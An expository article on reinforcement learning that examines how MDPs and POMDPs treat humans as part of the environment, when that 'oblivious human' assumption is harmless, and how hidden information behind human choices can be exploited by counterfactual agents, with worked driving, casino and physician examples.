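# Humans as Part of a Fixed Environment in Reinforcement Learning, and Models That Treat Them Explicitly

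## What does it mean to treat a human as part of the environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its theory divides the world into the *agent*, the artificial learner that chooses actions, and the *environment*, which is everything else that determines what the agent observes and what reward it gets. People have no separate category. A pedestrian, a patient or a customer is part of the environment, as the weather and the furniture are, and the standard mathematics treats that person's behaviour as one more regularity for the agent to learn.

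Treating a human as part of the environment often does no harm. But it can fail because people know things that the agent does not, change their behavior once they learn what the agent tends to do, and in many systems provide the reward themselves. Researchers have therefore built models in which the human has a role separate from the environment. Both the failures and the alternatives depend on the exact form of the standard model.

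### The standard model

Most of the theory uses the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has five parts, usually written (S, A, P, r, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state describes the whole situation at one moment.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- P is the transition function. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
- r is the reward function, which gives a number r(s, a) for taking action a in state s.
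- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In an MDP, the agent also observes the full state.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. People have policies too. The *discounted return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, each shrunk according to how late it comes:

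G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, gives several reasons for discounting future rewards. The future is uncertain, people and animals seem to prefer immediate rewards, and a discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return.

The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. It splits into the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

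Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ onwards. An agent that knows the action values of the best policy only needs to take the action with the highest value in each state.

### A car, a driver and a narrow road

Suppose a self-driving car meets a human driver coming the other way on a road too narrow for both. The car is the agent, and the state consists of the positions and speeds of the two vehicles. Both the car and the human driver can go or wait.

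Let h stand for the driver's action and μ(h | s, a) for the probability that the driver does h in state s when the car does a. Let F(s′ | s, a, h) stand for the physics, that is, where the vehicles end up given what both parties do. The MDP has no slot for h, so the modeller averages over it:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ(h | s, a) · F(s′ | s, a, h)

The sum runs over the driver's possible actions. P now combines all of the driver's behaviour with friction and momentum. In P, a one-in-ten chance that the driver keeps going is no different from a one-in-ten chance that the tyres slip on ice.

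In an invented example, the car receives a reward of 10 for getting through and −20 for a nose-to-nose standoff, after which somebody must reverse. If the car waits, the driver comes through first and the car gets its reward five steps later. With γ = 0.9, that is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. If the car goes and the driver holds back with probability p, the value of going is 10p − 20(1 − p), which is higher than the value of waiting when p is above roughly 0.86. The car should therefore go if p is 0.9 but wait if p is 0.8. The decision depends on the driver only through p, which the car can estimate by counting how often drivers held back in past encounters, without any model of what a driver is or wants.

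The car's sensors may not detect everything that matters, however, such as whether a driver is patient or in a hurry. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, covers this case. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) defines it by adding two parts to the MDP: a set O of observations and an observation function Ω, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. The state still changes by the same kind of rule, but the agent receives only the observation. It therefore has to remember past observations and, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, may have to reason about beliefs, which are probabilities over the states it could be in. Planning is also much harder to compute than in an MDP.

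On the narrow road, suppose half of all drivers are patient and always hold back, while the other half are hurried and hold back one time in five. The car's best guess for p is then 0.6, and it should wait. Now the other driver flashes the headlights. If patient drivers do this 60% of the time and hurried ones 10%, then by Bayes' rule the probability that this driver is patient rises from 1/2 to 6/7. The estimate of p rises to about 0.89, and the car should go. Zilberstein (2015) had this sort of signal in mind when writing in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* that autonomous cars among human drivers would have to read human social cues. In a POMDP, the driver's patience is a hidden part of the state, and the driver is still part of the environment.

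### Where people enter the problem

The oncoming driver is part of the *dynamics* because the driver's actions change the next state. Zilberstein distinguishes two ways to handle human actions when designing a system that sometimes needs human help. A type I system plans as if it were the only actor. For example, a Roomba vacuum cleaner may not represent the possibility that somebody could carry it upstairs, and the Curiosity rover on Mars goes into a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities, until engineers on Earth send a new plan. A type II system includes possible human actions, and the uncertainty about them, in its planning.

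People also act as *advisers*. A safety driver in the car's front seat might say "wait" or take the wheel. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, describe teachers who suggest or force an action, add information to the learner's state, or supply a more informative reward. In one of their earlier experiments, with simulated soccer, three minutes of human guidance saved seven hours of learning. They concede that an agent could in theory treat advice as ordinary sensory input, and so as part of the environment. But they object that the agent would then have to learn which inputs are advice and what they mean, when a programmer can build that in.

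A third way humans enter the environment is through *logged data*. Before the car drives, its makers may train it on recordings of human drivers. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the simplest use of such recordings, in which the agent learns from the gap between its behaviour and the expert's demonstrations. The recorded drivers are no longer present, but their policy determined which situations and actions the log contains. If a driver held back, the recording also omits the reason, which may have been a child on the verge whom the car's sensors would have missed.

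Finally, people are the source of *reward*. A passenger may score each trip, or an engineer may write the reward function in advance. Ye's definition makes reward part of the environment, so a person who scores the agent's behaviour is part of it too. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, objects that the usual academic picture of an agent facing a given environment hides the work people do to pick the problem, choose the states and actions, define the reward and decide when the agent is fit to deploy. Most research starts from an existing MDP, while a business usually has to construct one.

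One person can fill several of these roles at once. A passenger who grabs the wheel changes the car's path, shows it what to do, provides data for later training and signals displeasure. A model that captures only the change in path leaves out the other three effects.

### What "oblivious" means

Ye writes that the environment alone determines the transition probability and that no policy affects it. This is obvious for ice but a substantial claim about the driver. It means that in the same situation, after the same move by the car, the driver's possible responses have the same probabilities whatever policy the car follows. This assumption is often called "oblivious", but that word has several meanings in the literature.

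The oldest use comes from online learning, the study of repeated decisions in which a player picks an action each round and suffers a loss. Theorists imagine an adversary who sets the losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call the adversary oblivious if the loss in each round depends only on the player's current action and is the same for every history of earlier ones:

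fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) = fₜ(x′₁, …, x′ₜ₋₁, xₜ)

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of a small investor who holds one stock at a time. The investor's trades are too small to move prices, so the market is oblivious to them, though prices may still change arbitrarily from day to day. An adversary that reacts to past actions is *adaptive*, and against such an adversary regret, the usual measure of success, is much less meaningful.

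Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) give the example of a program that is to take over treatment decisions from a physician who sees a patient over many visits. The program observes the patient's hormone level but not the patient's mood or economic circumstances, which the physician knows. They call an agent "experimental" if it acts on what it observes and is oblivious to the human instructor's presence. They prove that an agent that first looks at what the physician intends to do never does worse than an experimental agent.

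*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats human preferences as fixed. A human and an agent play many rounds for a shared reward, and only the human sees the current preference. Preferences may change from round to round, but their whole sequence is set before play begins, so the agent cannot influence what the human will want. The human's behaviour is not fixed, because the human runs a learning algorithm and adjusts as the game goes on.

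From here on, an *oblivious human* is a human modelled as a fixed rule of the environment that does not depend on the agent's policy. In the notation of the narrow road, μ(h | s, a) stays the same for every π. This usage is closest to that of *Characterizing the Limits of Autonomous Systems* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018), which says that most standard methods, including MDPs and POMDPs, assume the human component to be oblivious. It credits the point to Zilberstein, whose type I and type II systems differ in whether planning takes human actions into account.

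An oblivious human in this sense can still respond closely to the agent's actions. An MDP can model a driver who brakes every time the car edges forward, because the car's position is part of the state. By the online-learning definition, the same driver would count as adaptive, since what happens now depends on what the car did a second ago. A driver who never brakes for the car because they have heard that this make always gives way falls outside the MDP. If the manufacturer retrains its cars to give way less often and drivers hear about it, μ changes even though the road, the speeds and the car's current action are the same. The environment is then *policy-dependent*, meaning that its transitions or rewards depend on the agent's policy itself and not only on the actions it takes.

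### The division in current textbooks

Students still learn the two-part picture. Ye's textbook lists humans among the things the environment may contain. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of agents that keep learning, assigns everything apart from the agent to the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces single-agent learning with the same MDP definition and leaves the partially observable case to a footnote. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is more explicit about what the picture leaves out. It starts with an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an external environment, then simplifies twice, first by adding the Markov assumption and then by letting the observation reveal the state.

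Books about games are the main exception. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026; preface dated 2020) notes that other textbooks usually teach the subject through an agent acting alone, such as a robot working out a route, and instead uses two-player games such as chess and Go. In these games, the other party is a player with moves and aims. But the driver on the narrow road does not have exactly opposed interests or the same view of the situation, unlike the opponent a program faces when it learns chess by playing against itself.

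In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize this imbalance, which they call the "environment spotlight". Researchers have standard mathematical models of an environment, such as the MDP, the POMDP and the bandit (a simpler problem in which the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options), but no clear standard model of an agent. Q-learning, a popular algorithm that estimates action values, does not qualify because it is one way an agent could work, not a general description of what an agent is. Abel and colleagues want the field to develop such a description alongside its models of environments.

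Their complaint is about artificial agents, but the gap also matters for people. A modeller who wants to take the driver out of P and treat them as a second decision-maker has no standard way to represent them. Zilberstein listed some of the difficulties in 2015: no complete working model of human cognition exists, people's competence changes as they learn, they need time to switch attention, and even experts make mistakes. By contrast, Abel and colleagues point out that every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and does not change over time, and that dynamic programming, which works backwards from later values to earlier ones, can find it. This guarantee depends on a single fixed P, which means a fixed μ when the environment includes a human.

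## When is it harmless to leave the human inside the environment?

If a person follows a fixed policy, an agent loses nothing by treating that person as part of the environment. It can learn to do as well against them as any other agent could, even one with a detailed theory of the person's mind. The agent can also treat a person with moods, a memory or a settled character as part of the environment, but this requires a larger model. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states both results in one proposition about stochastic games, which are MDPs with several players who each have their own actions and rewards.

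### A human with a fixed rule

The proposition fixes the policies of all players but one and shows that the remaining player faces an ordinary MDP. On the narrow road, the argument has four steps:

1. Fix the driver's rule μ(h | s, a), which makes the driver an oblivious human.
2. Average over the driver's possible actions, as before, to get P(s′ | s, a) from μ and the physics F. These probabilities add up to 1 over all next states s′, because those in μ and F do, and they depend only on s and a. P is therefore an ordinary transition function.
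3. Average the reward in the same way. If r(s, a, h) is the reward when the driver does h, then r(s, a) = Σ μ(h | s, a) · r(s, a, h).
4. Compare returns. Under any policy π, the car reaches each state with the same probability in the MDP as it does against the real driver, and it expects the same reward at each step. Every policy therefore has the same expected return in both, and the best policy in one is the best in the other.

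A *best response* is a policy that earns the most reward against a given policy of the other party. Solving the MDP thus means taking this driver's habits as given and finding a best response to them. If the driver always gives way, the best response is to go every time, however unfair that may seem to the driver.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, apply the same reduction to human partners in a cooking game. If they knew the human's policy, they could put it into the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning. Training with a real person at every step would be impractical, so they train a model on recorded human play and use it in the person's place. The agent then learns a best response to the model, which is a good response to the person only if the model behaves like the person.

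### A human with moods, memory or a type

Suppose that the driver's choice also depends on something inside the driver, written m. It could be a mood that drifts, a memory of recent events, or a *type*, meaning a trait that stays the same throughout. The driver's rule becomes μ(h | s, m, a), and a second rule U gives the probability of each next value m′. The modeller now adds m to the state:

P(s′, m′ | s, m, a) = Σ μ(h | s, m, a) · F(s′ | s, a, h) · U(m′ | m, s, a, h)

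This is again a fixed transition function, but over pairs (s, m) instead of s alone. The car would face an MDP if it could see m, but it can't, so it faces a POMDP in which m is the hidden part of the state. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (Li, Isele and colleagues, 2023) models a simulated road junction this way. Each driver has a hidden trait, conservative or aggressive, and a hidden intention, to yield or not.

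Replacing the hidden m with the agent's belief about m turns the problem back into an MDP. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each observation. The belief summarizes everything in the agent's past that helps predict the future, so a process whose states are beliefs has the Markov property.

To see what the larger model adds, suppose that half of all drivers are courteous and yield with probability 0.9, while the other half are hurried and yield with probability 0.2. A model without memory predicts ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.55 for every driver at every moment. Now the car is queueing at the narrow stretch and sees the oncoming driver yield to the vehicle in front. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this driver is courteous is

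(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The chance that the same driver yields again is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or about 0.77. With the rewards used earlier, waiting is worth 5.9 and going is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of yielding.

| What the car has seen this driver do | Probability of "courteous" | Predicted chance of yielding | Value of going |
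|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.55 | −3.5 |
| Refuse once | 0.11 | 0.28 | −11.7 |
| Yield once | 0.82 | 0.77 | 3.2 |
| Yield twice | 0.95 | 0.87 | 6.0 |

After two yields the POMDP car goes, while the memoryless car waits forever. The memoryless model's figure of 0.55 is correct as an average over drivers, and the model is wrong only about sequences. It puts the probability of two yields in a row at 0.55², or 0.30, when the true figure is 0.425. If the car met each driver once, with nobody in front, it would have nothing to learn from, so the memoryless model would be just as good. Even when the car can learn from earlier yields, the loss from using the memoryless model is modest, since going against a driver who is certainly courteous is worth 7.0, which is 1.1 more than waiting.

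The loss can be larger on a busy motorway. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated a car that had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost of four lanes within a kilometre, among drivers ranging from timid to aggressive. One planner treated each driver's character as fresh random noise at every time step, as the memoryless model does. It drove safely but too cautiously, reaching the far lane in at most 80% of runs. Another planner assumed that every driver was normal. It often got across but caused many unsafe situations, such as hard braking. Compared with these two, a POMDP planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. The simulated drivers followed fixed formulas, so the experiment measures the benefit of modelling hidden driver types when the fixed-rule assumption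 is true, but does not test whether real drivers satisfy that assumption.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) identifies the same weakness in a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. The player can listen for growls before opening a door. When a second player may also open doors, a modeller can treat that as noise, with each door opening by itself 10% of the time. The first player's old observations then lose value, because the situation may have changed since. The first player also cannot learn the second player's tendencies, however long they play together, because the noise has a fixed rate.

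### What the assumption buys

When the human's rule is fixed, the optimal values and policy don't change, and simple procedures are certain to converge to them. One procedure starts with any guess at the value of each state and repeatedly recomputes the values from the immediate rewards and the current guesses. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds cut it to below 1% of its initial size. Every starting guess leads to the same final values. Another procedure is policy iteration. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes it as alternating between working out the action values of the current policy and switching to the action with the highest value in each state. It also converges to an optimal policy.

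An agent that does not know P can learn from experience with the same assurance. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015) notes that Q-learning finds the correct action values in the long run if all other decision-makers keep their policies fixed, but that there is no reason to expect this when everyone is learning at once.

The assumption also removes a problem that arises in games but not in MDPs. The usual solution to a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. The narrow road has at least two, one in which the car always goes and the driver always waits, and one in which the roles are reversed. The rewards don't determine which one the two parties should expect. Once the driver's policy is fixed, the car only has to respond to it.

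Choosing between equilibria can be hard even for players who want the same thing. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two learners share a reward and each has three actions. The reward is 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. It is −20 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 0 for any other mismatch. While the partner is still trying actions at random, the first action yields −3.3 on average, the second −4.7 and the third 1.3. Both learners therefore settle on the third and receive 4 instead of 10. If one of them were a person who always chose the first action, the other would face an MDP and learn to choose the first action too, for a reward of 10.

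POMDPs keep most of these advantages. They still have a single best achievable value and no equilibria to choose between. But the number of possible beliefs is infinite, and Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that even finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. An efficient exact method for large problems is therefore unlikely, and in practice designers use approximations.

### Does every human fit into a large enough POMDP?

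Defenders of the standard model can extend this reasoning to every human. What a person does depends on things such as the present situation, their mood, and what they have seen and read. If the modeller includes everything that affects the person's behaviour in the state, the person follows a fixed rule. A POMDP could then account for any human, and a failure would only show that the modeller left something out.

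If each encounter is a separate episode, a POMDP fails to model the driver described earlier, who never brakes because they have heard that this make of car always gives way. The driver arrives with an expectation m about the car. How common each expectation is depends on how the manufacturer's cars have behaved so far, and therefore on the cars' policy π. In a POMDP, the probabilities of the starting states cannot depend on π.

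To repair the argument, the episode must start earlier, before the first car leaves the factory. The state must then include every driver's expectations and every channel through which drivers learn about the cars, including their own encounters, friends' stories and news reports. The cars' past actions now produce the expectations step by step, through rules that do not depend on π. So the argument holds if all the channels are in the state and the agent's whole deployment counts as one episode.

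People can sometimes respond to the agent's policy directly, without going through its actions. If the manufacturer publishes the car's decision rules, drivers can respond to what the car would do in situations that have never occurred. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study learning in environments that respond to the policy directly in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. To fit such a case into a POMDP, the modeller has to treat the choice of policy as an action that people can observe. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) uses this construction for games against other learners. The state consists of all the players' policies, one step is a whole episode of the underlying game, and the action is the choice of a policy for the next episode.

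The construction is sound but rarely practical. Garrido-Merchán warns that a reduction that is valid for planning, when the model is known, may not be usable for learning. Learning algorithms typically average over many episodes. If the deployment is a single episode, the manufacturer gets only one and has no later episode in which to use what it learned. A simulator could supply more episodes, but building it would require specifying how people form expectations about cars, which is itself an explicit human model.

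Size is another obstacle. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) examines a simplified version of the policy-choosing construction. The number of samples in its guarantee grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the underlying game and with the number of players. In experiments with Matching Pennies, a two-player coin game, the number of samples also grew exponentially with the number of states and actions. To see why, suppose that each player's policy is a table with one number for each state and action, and that each number can take ten values. With two players, two states and two actions, there are eight numbers and so 10⁸ combinations. Adding a third state raises this to 10¹². The opponent in that study was a simple learning program, which is far easier to describe than a town full of drivers.

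Discounting is another obstacle. If γ is 0.9 per encounter, a reward 100 encounters later is multiplied by about 0.00003. Even a car with a perfect model of how its reputation spreads could therefore ignore its reputation, unless the designers also set γ very close to 1.

Finally, a POMDP with enough hidden state can fit any record of human behaviour. The existence of such a POMDP is therefore no evidence that the model in use, perhaps with two driver types and a one-minute horizon, is adequate.

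### Conditions for harmlessness

Whether the assumption does harm therefore depends on the particular model that the designers use. It does none if that model meets four conditions.

Leaving the human inside the environment is harmless only if the person follows a fixed rule, given the state in the model. The rule can be random, and it can involve moods or memories if the state includes them. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) gives the example of opponents who choose at random by a fixed rule and do not learn. Single-agent algorithms suffice in that case. When others do learn, an agent's expected return can change even though its own policy has not, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*.

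The rule and the mix of people must also be the same in training and deployment. Suppose the car was trained where half of all drivers are courteous, then moves to a town where only one in ten is, though each type of driver behaves as before. After two yields it still goes, expecting a value of 6.0, but the true value is about 0.5, so it should have waited.

A supervisor who leaves after training can cause a similar problem. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a human who stops an agent from stepping into lava and gives it a large negative reward. The agent cannot tell whether the human or the environment produced what it observed, but it does not need to, because it learns to avoid the lava either way. But if the human blocked the step without giving the penalty, the agent would learn that stepping towards lava has no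 effect, which would stop being true once the human left.

Leaving the human inside the environment is harmless only if people respond to the agent solely through events that the model contains. A driver who brakes when the agent's car edges forward meets this condition, but one who relies on the car's reputation meets it only if the state includes that reputation.

Lastly, the model must not leave out information in the person's choices that could change what the agent does. A driver's type is such information for the car in the queue, but not for a car that meets each driver once. The model also has to interpret the choices correctly. If the oncoming driver yielded twice because of a child on the verge whom the car's sensors missed, the two-type model would attribute both yields to courtesy, and the car would drive on towards the child.

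## What goes wrong when the human acts on information the agent cannot see?

The child on the verge is an example of *hidden information*, facts that affect both a person's choice and the outcome but that the agent does not observe. Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, call such facts *unobserved confounders*. An agent that ignores them misses what it could learn about the situation from people's choices. If it learns from records of those choices, it can also misjudge the effects of its own actions. Both problems arise even with an oblivious human, whose rule never changes.

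### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

The simplest case is a bandit with two options, such as the casino with two slot machines in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015). The casino has discovered that it can predict which machine a gambler will pick if it knows both whether the gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other, and gamblers do not know that either affects their choice. The machines detect both and adjust their chance of paying out accordingly.

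| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 pays out | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Machine 2 pays out | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Gambler's own choice | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 2 | Machine 1 |

The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors check this by sending gamblers to machines at random. Each machine then pays out with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30, and the casino passes. But gamblers who choose for themselves always pick the machine that pays out less often, and they win only 15% of the time.

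The inspectors measured E[Y | do(x)], the expected payout Y when someone else sets the machine to x, regardless of which machine the gambler would have chosen. Standard bandit algorithms estimate the same quantity, because they also pick a machine without taking the gambler's intended choice into account. The expected payout is 0.30 for both machines, so these algorithms have no basis for preferring one, however much data they collect.

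A better guide is E[Yₓ | x′], the expected payout of machine x among gamblers who were about to play machine x′. Gamblers about to play machine 1 are either sober and facing machines that are not blinking, or drunk and facing machines that are. For them, machine 1 pays (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15, while machine 2 pays (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. The payouts are reversed for gamblers about to play machine 2. The best policy is therefore for gamblers to notice which machine they are about to play and then play the other, which triples the payout rate. The inspectors' 0.30 is the average of 0.15 and 0.45, so it does not show this difference.

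With two machines, a player could work out the 0.45 without trying the reversed policy. Half of all gamblers choose machine 1 and win 15% of the time on it. If all gamblers playing machine 1 would win 30% of the time, the other half must win 45% of the time on it. With three or more machines, this subtraction leaves too many unknowns. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose a different experiment, which interrupts each gambler just before the play, records the intended choice, and then picks a machine at random.

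In simulations of 1,000 rounds, standard Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the current probability that it is the best, had a regret of about 150. Regret here is the total shortfall against a player who knows both hidden facts and always picks the better machine. A regret of 150 is 0.15 per round, the gap between 0.45 and 0.30. Thompson sampling that also used the intended choice as an input had a regret of 11, and a version that started with data on ordinary gamblers' winnings had 0.9.

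### The physician who sees more than the agent

Zhang and Bareinboim extend the idea to a sequence of decisions, using the example of an agent that is to replace a physician. The decision at each visit is whether to give a drug. The state is the patient's level of the hormone corticosteroid, which is low or high. The reward is 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if not. The physician knows the patient's mood and wealth, but the hospital withholds them from the agent for privacy reasons. The agent otherwise has a complete model of how each treatment affects the next steroid level and how often patients recover. The physician and the agent have the same goal, so the hidden information is about the patient. Assistance games address the separate problem of a goal that is hidden from the agent.

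Zhang and Bareinboim compare two kinds of agent:

- The *experimental agent* ignores the physician and chooses a treatment from the steroid levels so far and its own past actions.
- The *counterfactual agent* also observes the treatment that the physician intends, at this visit and all earlier ones, before it acts. It can follow the physician or do something else.

The chance that the patient is healthy depends on all the facts together:

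| Steroid level | Mood | Wealth | With drug | Without drug | Physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | Wealthy | 0.9 | 0.2 | No drug |
| Low | Good | Poor | 0.2 | 0.9 | Drug |
| Low | Bad | Wealthy | 0.3 | 0.8 | Drug |
| Low | Bad | Poor | 0.8 | 0.3 | No drug |
| High | Good | Wealthy | 0.2 | 0.7 | Drug |
| High | Good | Poor | 0.7 | 0.2 | No drug |
| High | Bad | Wealthy | 0.8 | 0.1 | No drug |
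| High | Bad | Poor | 0.1 | 0.8 | Drug |

The four combinations of mood and wealth are equally likely at every visit. At a low steroid level, giving the drug to everyone therefore yields (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.55, and so does giving it to no one. The physician picks the worse treatment in every row and gets (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.25. Always doing the opposite of what the physician intends yields 0.85. The high level follows the same pattern:

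| Steroid level | Drug for everyone | Drug for no one | Physician's choice | Opposite of physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

To the experimental agent, both treatments look equally good at either level. It can only try to keep the patient at the low level, where each of these policies earns 0.10 more per visit. In the simulations this hardly mattered. The experimental agent collected a cumulative reward of about 12,160, compared with 12,150 for choosing at random, 4,650 for the physician and 19,650 for the counterfactual agent. (With the stated discount factor of 0.99, a discounted sum could not exceed 100, so these totals must be on another scale, and only the comparison between them is informative.)

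### Why a bad adviser is still informative

The physician's advice is valuable because it is consistently wrong. When the steroid level is low and the physician intends to withhold the drug, the patient is either wealthy and in a good mood or poor and in a bad one. The agent can't tell which, but the drug is the better treatment in both cases. On a yes-or-no question, an adviser who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. A physician who decided by coin toss would get better results for patients, 0.55 instead of 0.25, but the agent would learn nothing from that physician's intentions.

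A physician who advises an agent will plausibly notice things that the agent misses and handle some of them badly. Few physicians are always wrong, and if one were always right, the agent should simply follow the advice and the hospital would gain nothing by adding it. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2026) constructs an example with two facts, each true half the time. Everyone observes the first fact, but only the human observes the second. The human chooses between two actions by following the second fact, which is right when the first fact is true and wrong when it is false. The human earns 0.6 on average, and the best agent without advice earns 0.4. An agent that follows the human when the first fact is true and reverses the human's choice when it is false earns 1.0.

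### When the agent can do without the human

The counterfactual agent never does worse than the experimental one because it can always ignore the advice. Zhang and Bareinboim also prove that the two do equally well if the human's choice depends only on things that the agent observes. Any remaining variation in the human's choices is then noise unrelated to the outcome, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring the advice.

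However, advice can reflect hidden information and still not help the agent. Suppose the human in Wang and colleagues' example follows the hidden fact only with probability 1 − ε. The best agent with advice then earns |0.7 − ε| + |ε − 0.3|, which equals 0.4 for every ε from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent earns the same amount without advice. A human who follows the hidden fact 65% of the time reveals something about it, but too little to change what the agent should do. For a choice between two actions, Wang and colleagues prove that advice improves on the best policy without it exactly when, in some situation the agent can observe, the better action depends on what the human chose.

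The agent in the physician example began with a complete model and still needed the physician at every visit. These results contradict a common view of the role of people in reinforcement learning. Much research treats human trainers as a source of knowledge for an agent that is still learning, which suggests that the agent can do without them once it has learned enough.

The gap remains when the agent must also learn the model. In a second simulation, the experimental agent's average reward was 50.2, about the same as for random choice (49.2), while the counterfactual agent's was 79.3. The counterfactual agent needed about 25 episodes to settle on its policy. Giving it 5,000 of the physician's logged decisions at the start cut this to about two, because it had already learned from the log what happens when it follows the physician.

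*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* generalizes the comparison for bandits. With K options and T rounds, an agent that takes the intended choice into account can keep its total regret below a constant times K√(T log T), so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If an agent ignores the intended choice, its average loss in some bandits stays at 0.5 per round or more, however long it plays. For example, if a hidden coin toss decides which of two machines will pay out and the gambler always leans towards the wrong one, reversing the gambler's choice wins every round, while ignoring it wins half of them.

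### Rationing the human's advice

Keeping a physician at every visit defeats much of the purpose of automation. Zhang and Bareinboim call this a trade-off between autonomy and optimality. They define a *hybrid agent* that decides at each step, from the observed state, whether to consult the human. The agent may consult the human for at most a fraction δ of the time, with later steps discounted. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an autonomous car that may ask its driver for input during at most 10% of the driving time.

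Finding the best hybrid policy is harder than solving an ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP can be written as a linear program, which means maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. The hybrid agent must satisfy additional constraints, such as not basing its action on advice it hasn't requested. These constraints make the problem nonlinear and nonconvex, though approximate methods exist.

| Share of time the agent may use advice | Cumulative reward | Share of the possible gain |
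|---|---|---|
| None | 12,160 | 0% |
| 10% | 13,020 | 11% |
| 50% | 15,580 | 46% |
| 90% | 18,740 | 88% |
| All | 19,650 | 100% |

The gain is roughly proportional to the amount of advice because advice helps equally at both steroid levels in this example, raising the expected reward by 0.30 at each (from 0.55 to 0.85 at the low level). Where advice matters only in a few recognizable situations, a small amount could provide most of the benefit. A self-driving car, for example, might need its safety driver near schools but hardly ever on an empty motorway. The calculation also leaves out the effort of staying ready to advise. The physician must already have examined the patient, and the driver must already have been watching the road, to have an opinion the agent could use.

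### Adding the human's choice to the observation

The counterfactual agent still fits into a POMDP. The full state consists of the observed part s and the hidden part u, here the patient's mood and wealth. The agent used to observe only s, and now it observes s together with the human's intended choice x′. It updates its belief about u by Bayes' rule:

new belief in u ∝ (probability that this human chooses x′ given s and u) × (old belief in u)

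At a low steroid level, the agent initially assigns probability 1/4 to each combination of mood and wealth. When it learns that the physician intends to withhold the drug, the probabilities of two combinations rise to 1/2 and the other two fall to 0. The agent needs the physician's decision rule to make this update, so it needs a model of the human, even if that model is only a table of probabilities.

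An MDP is enough when the hidden facts are drawn afresh at each step and affect only the human's choice, the reward and the next observed state. Earlier advice then adds nothing useful about the present beyond the current state and advice, so the modeller can treat the pair (s, x′) as the state and use standard algorithms. The agent doesn't need to know the physician's decision rule in advance, because it can count how often patients recover for each combination of steroid level, intended treatment and actual treatment.

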